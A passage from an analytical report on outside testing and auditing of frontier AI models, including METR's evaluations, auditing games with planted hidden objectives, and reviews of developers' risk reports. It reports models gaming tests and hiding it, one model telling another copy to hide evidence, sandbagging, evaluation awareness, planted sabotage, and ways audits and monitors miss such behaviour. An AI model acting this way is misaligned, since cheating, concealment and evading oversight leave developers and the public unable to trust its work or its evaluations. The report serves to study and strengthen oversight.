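where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. If a model completes nearly all of the tasks, the value of *h* lies at or beyond the longest ones, and a handful of results can move it a long way.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of doing the work. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

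| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each treatment makes a different assumption. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success treats finding a shortcut as equal to doing the task. Leaving it out also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which determine the upper end of the curve. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

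Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon of over 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Seven months earlier, the decision about how to count cheating runs had made far less difference. METR found 14 such runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes would have raised its horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

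METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends less on independent evidence than a reader would expect from an outside test. METR already had the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought, and more access of the same kind would probably not have made the tasks harder to cheat on.

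### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the best it can do. If elicitation is weak, a test can miss a dangerous capability even when the testers report their results honestly. The mistake can be hard to spot because the model did fail the tasks it was given.

The software used to run a test can change a model's score by a surprising amount. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test software. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same model scored 38.3% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but a tester who wanted to know whether the model was near human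 level would draw very different conclusions from the two scores.

METR looked for this problem in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tried OpenAI's own software for running the model, which appeared to do worse than METR's. It allowed the model more text per task than it had allowed in any earlier test, though the extra text made little difference beyond a certain point. It also removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. None of this changed METR's view of the risk. But the checks covered only methods that METR knew about, and for the rest METR relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared the important ones. A developer could forget to mention a technique, withhold one, or discover one a month after the test.

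Testers can also allow a wide margin for error. METR extrapolated aggressively from its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result and estimated that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, a level it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. With that margin, an elicitation error of an hour or two hardly mattered. By June 2026, two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were above 20 hours, and METR could no longer rely much on the margin.

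### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of conduct, where the tester wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is watching. In a test of ability, recognising the test does not by itself enable a model to solve a problem it otherwise couldn't.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Another measure is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of one set of automated tests.

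The second measure gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of how often a model says it is being tested. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes further analysis by Anthropic suggesting that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't write about them. Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, another 2026 model, "significant". A fall in the rate of such remarks is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may recognise fewer tests or just comment on them less.

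METR tested how GPT-5.1-Codex-Max behaved in 30 runs across three fictional scenarios, involving murder, blackmail and leaking, and the model never took the harmful action. If it had a 10% chance of doing so in each run, METR would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing no harmful actions. The result is therefore decent evidence against frequent bad behaviour in those scenarios. It is much weaker evidence about real use, because METR thought the model could fairly easily recognise METR's own tasks as tests, and these scenarios may have been at least as easy to recognise.

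Researchers disagree about how serious this has become. In a statement quoted by NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for any goal far beyond the task at hand. The two views are compatible, since a model could recognise tests without having much of a plan for responding to them. But Mallen's evidence comes partly from watching models, so it will weaken if they get better at noticing when they are being watched.

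In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also advised readers to consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would also produce a reassuring result on an ability test. METR had no good way to rule it out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it looked for signs of it in the model's chain of thought. It examined 81 transcripts, 30 by hand and the rest with a monitor based on an earlier model, GPT-5. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all of them to be false alarms.

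The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier collection, but those examples contained written reasoning for it to find. It would miss a model that underperformed without writing about it. METR therefore also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR conceded that it might not have found direct evidence even if the model was sandbagging.

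The better evidence that the model was not holding back was indirect. METR's score matched the trend from earlier models, what OpenAI expected from the amount of computing power used, and the results of other tests. To hold back unnoticed, the model would have had to do so by a similar amount on every test, and METR thought it was too unreliable to manage this. The argument is reasonable for a model that makes small, predictable gains, but it would be harder to make for one expected to improve suddenly, because testers would have no reliable trend to compare it with.

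Developers also look for sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring of internal use found none. Anthropic ran most of the tests of that model itself, so outsiders mostly have to take this finding on trust.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was visible. The model cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done, and OpenAI's records included cases where it tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. Because OpenAI had caught this behaviour and told METR about it, METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also catch something worse. By the same reasoning, a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal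 systems.

A clean result from a short test is hard to use, because inspectors can't tell from it whether the company fixed the bad behaviour or accidentally trained its model to leave fewer traces. Fewer signs of bad behaviour should usually count as good news, and a company that fixed the problem would want credit for it.

### When the released model is not the tested model

Developers keep changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one that OpenAI "stated to be" representative of the launch version. Such a statement can turn out to be wrong even if it was made honestly. Changes to the model also make it difficult to repeat a developer's own test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that this may require a near-identical version of the model, which is often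 hard to get.

The best-known mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model arose in a popularity ranking. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The score was correct, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference, but LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer.

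Statistical tests can help detect a switch. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to two interfaces and compared the distributions of answers. With about ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77% across the kinds of alteration they tried. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text have difficulty detecting subtle alterations and cases where the provider mixes answers from two models.

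AAL-2 auditors would compare the tested model with the released one in a similar way. But the released model will usually have different filters and instructions, so a difference would not show that the weights had changed. Even if the two matched, some customers might be getting a different version.

Repeating the safety tests after release may be more useful. SecureBio did some of this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, it tested what the model could do with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. Afterwards it tested the safeguards, which the earlier tests could not assess because the filters were off. The released system refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, while the best systems refuse over 90%.

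### The argument over black-box access

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading private models had little more than black-box access and some summary documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Casper and colleagues published that month, argues that such testers struggle to search the vast number of possible inputs and can't study the parts of a system, such as its filters, separately.

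Casper and colleagues argue that internal access could also provide some of the positive evidence that a string of failed attacks cannot. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether the model's internal computation distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model can't be adapting its answers to that difference. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody at the time knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

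They also cite attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers designed some of the most effective ones using the full internals of openly available models, then tried them on the private models. Black-box testers could therefore get some of the benefits of white-box methods, but only indirectly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later that year, is more favourable to black-box tests. It points out that they work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access, and it asks when an auditor needs deeper access. Both papers treat black-box access as a minimum, so the practical question is how much risk the additional access creates.

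Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access, since somebody could steal the weights or a competitor could learn trade secrets from the training methods. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce these risks. Auditors could run internal tests through an interface that never gives them the weights, work in a secure room at the company, or sign contracts like those that bind financial auditors. They admit that the interface is technically difficult, because some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct part of the weights. They also argue that employees may leak more than auditors would, since rival companies regularly try to hire a developer's employees.

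Access has since improved, although less than Casper and colleagues wanted. By 2025 and 2026, OpenAI was giving some testers models without guardrails, raw chains of thought, its own test results and answers to written questions. Chains of thought have become especially important. They were hardly an issue when Casper and colleagues wrote, because developers had not yet released models that reason at length before answering. But a chain of thought is still text the model produces, and Casper and colleagues had already warned that a model's explanation of a decision may not match how it reached that decision.

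For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still worked through an API, and its list of what OpenAI provided includes no weights or internal computation. Outsiders may also lack the equipment for some of the stronger tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI fine-tuned them itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside experts to review the methods and results, saying that few groups outside the major companies could run such experiments. The reviewers got OpenAI to change its procedure, but they did not run an experiment of their own.

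Experiments can partly show how much more an auditor would find with white-box access. Researchers have hidden a fault in a model, asked teams with different access to find it, and compared the results.

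## An experiment in which auditors search for a fault planted in a model

People rarely find out what a real audit missed, which is why nobody has tested the detection claims attached to the four assurance levels. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model, and auditors search for it without knowing what it is. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check whether the auditors found it.

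Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

### The planted objective

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, including some that score well only because the reward model has a flaw. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that pursued high scores even when this did not serve the user, and that did not disclose that it was doing so.

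*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional research paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

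The remaining preferences served as a check. The model had only read about these, but it acted on them too, so it seemed to have learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models like, and not just 47 separate habits. An auditor who noticed the chocolate would therefore have found a symptom, but a team had to work out the aim behind it to win the game.

### Three teams out of four

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams of researchers were asked to look for worrying behaviour in the model and explain its cause, without knowing the model's objective. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only API access and failed "despite extensive efforts". Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on such audits.

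The winning teams searched the training data, where the invented documents describe the preferences outright, and tried unusual prompts. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. Some of these features were active when the model was pursuing its hidden objective, even in response to innocent questions.

One prompting trick was to have the model write the user's next message. It worked because the model had been trained to keep its secret only when it answered as the assistant. Marks said that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Auditors can use this trick without access to the weights, but they need control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a chat interface may not allow.

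The trick produced useful information in only 1.2% of samples. At that rate, an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant did better, at 11.4%. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes training the same kind of objective into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After that model was also trained in concealment, the rate for both methods fell to nearly zero. An auditor who had learned these methods on the original model could have used them on the replica and wrongly cleared it.

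### What four teams can establish

The game shows that people can find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it, which was far from certain beforehand. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed or which kind of access they need.

If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with only API access. Three successes in three attempts are also limited evidence of a high success rate with full access. If the real rate were only 37%, all three teams would still succeed about one time in 20.

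The teams differed in people and methods as well as access, and a more skilled team with only an API might have won. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* acknowledges that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is "near-impossible". A team also cannot repeat the game, because it knows the answer after the first attempt.

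A better comparison would keep the auditor the same and change one resource at a time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this for three audit tasks, including one where the auditor must tell whether a model's reply is a lie. It varies how many of the model's internal layers the auditor can see, how many questions the auditor can ask, and the size of the network the auditor trains to do the checking.

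The game is also a limited guide to audits of companies because, although the model was deceptive, the people supplying the evidence were honest. They had no reason to remove the incriminating documents from the training data. A developer who left them out, whether on purpose or because nobody remembered them, would have deprived the auditors of one of the best ways to find the answer. The game therefore provides almost no evidence of how auditors would do with a dishonest developer.

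### Training data or weights

The three winning teams had both the model's weights and its training data. Later work suggests that much of their success came from the data, which is easier to get than the weights.

Researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder in the original game on the invented documents, so it was not the pure white-box tool it looks like. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI auditors, which could succeed with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the tool may have worked partly as a complicated way of searching the training data, and write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

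Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found a way to win without the data. Their tool uses two copies of the model under examination. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. If *h* is the original snapshot, as a list of numbers, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of

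‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The description has to carry real information about the model's internal state, or the second copy couldn't rebuild it.

An AI auditor with this tool would get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity, and find phrases such as "known reward model biases". AI auditors found the fault this way without seeing any training data, so access to the weights can be enough to find a planted fault, given a tool that didn't exist when the human teams did the exercise. The tool also produces false details. It may correctly indicate that a text is about a royal dynasty and then name a king whom the text never mentions, so an auditor has to confirm its output by other means.

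AI auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. Those with access to everything tended to assume that the fault came from later training and spent their time looking there. A human team with a few weeks and a very large archive could easily make the same mistake, and a developer could cause it in good faith by handing over everything at once.

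### Detection rates with AI auditors

AI auditors can repeat the same search hundreds of times without remembering the answer, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. In the first results, which Anthropic reported in July 2025, a single AI auditor found the original planted fault in only 13% of attempts, even though it could chat with the model, search data and use tools for looking inside the model. It tended to stick with an early theory. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

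That is a large improvement, but four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would already include a correct answer about 43% of the time. Running many auditors therefore helped less than one might hope, either because they made the same mistakes or because the correct finding wasn't picked out from the wrong ones. Anthropic also warns that it used this puzzle while developing the auditor, so the figures may be unrepresentative.

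The company's other tests were each easier in an important way. One agent, given a behaviour to look for, built tests that correctly separated models with that behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Another agent, working without a specified behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They put each behaviour into four models, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it named ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run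 counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the AI auditor had | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of another AI auditor's conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many raw texts for the target to continue | Black-box, with control of the raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that set up many user messages for the target to write | Black-box, with control of the raw text | 53.2% |
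| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many openings for the target's answers | Black-box, with control of the raw text | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The white-box tools in *AuditBench* did worse than the best black-box ones, which seems to contradict the original game. But none of the *AuditBench* auditors could search the training data, and if the data was what mattered in the original game, the two results are fairly consistent. The most successful black-box tools also needed more control than a normal customer gets.

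The tool for making models more honest hindered the auditor because it led the models to report faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. Other white-box tools sometimes helped a lot. One set of models argued against AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one version, the auditor found this fault in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. Looking inside the model with a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, but black-box tools with a second model writing the prompts raised it to 15.

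The auditor often failed even when it had the right evidence. When it had a tool for continuing raw text but no second model to run the tool, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. In another case, summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the auditor mistook this for flattery. A more capable auditor might get much more out of the white-box tools, so the ranking in the table could change as models improve.

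How a model acquired its fault affected the auditor's success about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Marks had told VentureBeat that a developer could give a model to the best available auditors and that "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance can be roughly estimated from these success rates. Even if the auditor never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a hidden fault from 20% to about 11% for the easiest models, and only to about 16% for the hardest.

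The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

### False alarms

Most of these experiments measure how well auditors find a planted fault, but not how often they report a fault in a sound model, which readers also need to know. The four human teams all examined the same faulty model, and every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so an auditor who reported a fault in every model would never have raised a false alarm about a sound one. The scoring rule in *AuditBench* is especially lenient, because it doesn't penalize an auditor for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. A real audit report that listed ten suspected faults, nine of them imaginary, would be hard to act on.

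In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without that training. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the five models. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

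Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two innocent models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker, because there were only two innocent models. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time. A probability just under 50% also wouldn't do much to clear a model in a real audit, and Bowman saw warning signs in the innocent models that he would have wanted to follow up.

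The AI agent alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall report left it out for the other two models, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the models that did not sabotage. Bowman identified those two by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An outside auditor who received only the overall report and the averages would probably have passed both models, even though the developer had accurately recorded their sabotage.

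This test was also easy in one respect, as its title indicates, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors. Treutlein and colleagues expect that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, because an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks instead of relying on a single damning conversation.

### Planted faults and natural ones

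All these rates come from faults that somebody put there, and a natural fault could be easier or harder to find.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that emerge during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. In the original game, the training data also contained an even bigger clue, documents that explained the fault in plain English. No developer is likely to have such documents about a fault it doesn't know exists.

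But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that an outside reviewer cannot recognise the reward-model preferences from the model's answers alone, because the researchers invented them. For example, chocolate in a recipe doesn't look like a fault to anyone who hasn't read the fictional paper. A natural fault may belong to a type that auditors already know. The models with planted faults had also been trained to hide them, whereas a model with an accidental fault might never get such training.

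The researchers don't claim to have settled whether planted faults resemble natural ones. Anthropic accepts that artificial behaviours may not represent those in real models, but argues that planting them makes it possible to measure what an auditor misses. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues add that the objective in the original game is at least a realistic kind, because leading models do learn to exploit flaws in reward models. The most practical reply is in *AuditBench*, where Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds of planted fault, since nobody knows which kind is most like a natural one. That seems right, though natural faults may still be unlike any of them. The gap between 51% and 22% came from changing only the training method, so a reader should be wary of applying any single detection rate to a commercial model.

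Auditors have used the same tools to find faults that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its internal activity, which suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led them to search the training data, where they confirmed the cause by finding faulty examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

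A case like this shows that the tools work outside the game, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other natural faults the audit missed. The people who found the fault also worked at Anthropic and had access to the weights, the data and the staff who built both. Outsiders usually learn about such findings from the developer's own report.

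## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that one of its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outsider can check the argument without testing the model. The reviewer reads the full text, including parts the public won't see, questions the developer about it, and publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR lists four reviews of roughly this kind between October 2025 and May 2026, one for OpenAI and three for Anthropic.

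### OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments

The OpenAI review was the narrowest, covering OpenAI's own attempts to make gpt-oss dangerous through fine-tuning. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. OpenAI's researchers then met the reviewers. The early results and transcripts came from another model, o4-mini.

OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could comment on. They could suggest extra tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, as long as the suggestions concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

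METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. One urgent request concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have changed the overall verdict. An early version of ProtocolQA overstated models' scores. OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

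The main dispute was over what results would make OpenAI classify a model as having "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy treats a model as dangerous. When METR asked, OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR therefore had to trust that the thresholds came before the results. It could judge whether the experiments were well designed, but not whether the results reached the thresholds.

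### Anthropic's first sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a company's files in much more depth. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic's reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

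Over about two months, METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, samples of test data, and evidence Anthropic had used to decide the model was below one of its danger thresholds. METR could also talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic kept revising its report.

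The most important remaining disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 could not keep up a deception without planning it in writing, where monitors would see it. METR thought that training could teach a model to avoid mentioning bad motives out of habit, as a person might avoid a subject. The model might also learn to recognise tests without writing about it, which would weaken the behavioural tests Anthropic relied on. The auditing game did not much reassure METR either, because the planted fault was broad and easy to trigger. Finding it was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

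METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which it called an assurance checklist. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic had told METR everything that researchers would consider essential. The answers are Anthropic's own statements, and METR could not publish them, but it asked Anthropic to make them available to Anthropic employees, which would let anyone who knew an answer was wrong object.

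METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is a weak check, because someone who works on one part of a model's training may know little about the rest. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

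Anthropic corrected one answer after METR asked for details. It had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. It then investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report. This is a good result for the method, but it depended on Anthropic being willing to look again and report what it found, and a dishonest developer could have simply given METR another reassuring answer.

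### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had removed from the public text, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

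METR had two major objections. First, Anthropic had not analysed in depth how far the model recognised artificial test scenarios, or how this changed its behaviour. METR already knew of several kinds of misbehaviour, including 19 runs in which the model cheated on METR's own tasks, and suspected that others remained undiscovered. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do.

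Anthropic resolved some smaller objections in private messages. For example, it had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked these and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then reduced the severity of its objection. Anthropic also disclosed problems with a test of the model's ability to carry out a secret task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

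The evidence for an upper limit came mainly from a survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In March 2026, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, and worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

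Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined another Anthropic argument that depended on the same survey. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. This time Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its own research. It also disclosed that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different".

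The miscount was small and may well have been an honest mistake. But METR had repeated it in March, after weeks of access to non-public material, and it was discovered only when Anthropic provided more detail.

A correct count would not have fixed the survey's other problems. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR also pointed out that employees could tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic wanted to rule something out. It had found in its own research that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it.

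METR still agreed with the conclusion, though mainly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR's own tests supported it, and in months of public use there had been no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who hears only that METR agreed would probably think much better of Anthropic's evidence than METR did.

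Months of uneventful public use also can't inform the decision to release a model, because they come after it. When this review appeared in May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates that model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews, one based on Anthropic's original report and one that takes account of Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends the version based on the original report, which is sensible because a developer's uncorrected mistakes are some of the best evidence of how careful it is when no outsider is checking.

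### A sound argument with a false premise

A reviewer can often tell from careful reading whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. METR could see from Anthropic's public report alone that ruling out full automation of research does not rule out a dangerous speed-up. It could see from the survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately, that a "<50%" answer can't support a claim of very low risk. The internal material also let METR check whether Anthropic had considered evidence against its own conclusion. But an argument can be valid and take account of contrary evidence, yet still rest on a false premise.

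Suppose a developer argues as follows:

1. If no training run scored the model on its chain of thought, a model planning something harmful and complicated would probably write about the plan there.
2. No training run did this.
3. Monitors read the chains of thought over months of use and found no such plans.
4. The model is therefore probably not planning anything of that kind.

A reviewer can ask how good the monitors are, and can dispute the first step, as METR did for Opus 4. The second step concerns what happened on the developer's computers, so a reviewer who sees only documents and answers has to take the developer's word for it. In a made-up example, a reviewer would be 95% confident in the conclusion if the statement about training were true and 60% confident if it were false. If the reviewer thinks the statement is 80% likely to be true, their confidence in the conclusion should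 be 88%. Checking the statement against records could raise that to 95% or lower it to 60%.

A developer can be unaware that its training exposed a model's chain of thought to scoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did this in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. An earlier, separate error had affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training. Anyone at Anthropic who had said during that period that no such training took place would have been wrong, though in good faith.

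The record that would test the statement is the exact text that each run sent to the reward function, the program that scores the model's attempts. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is

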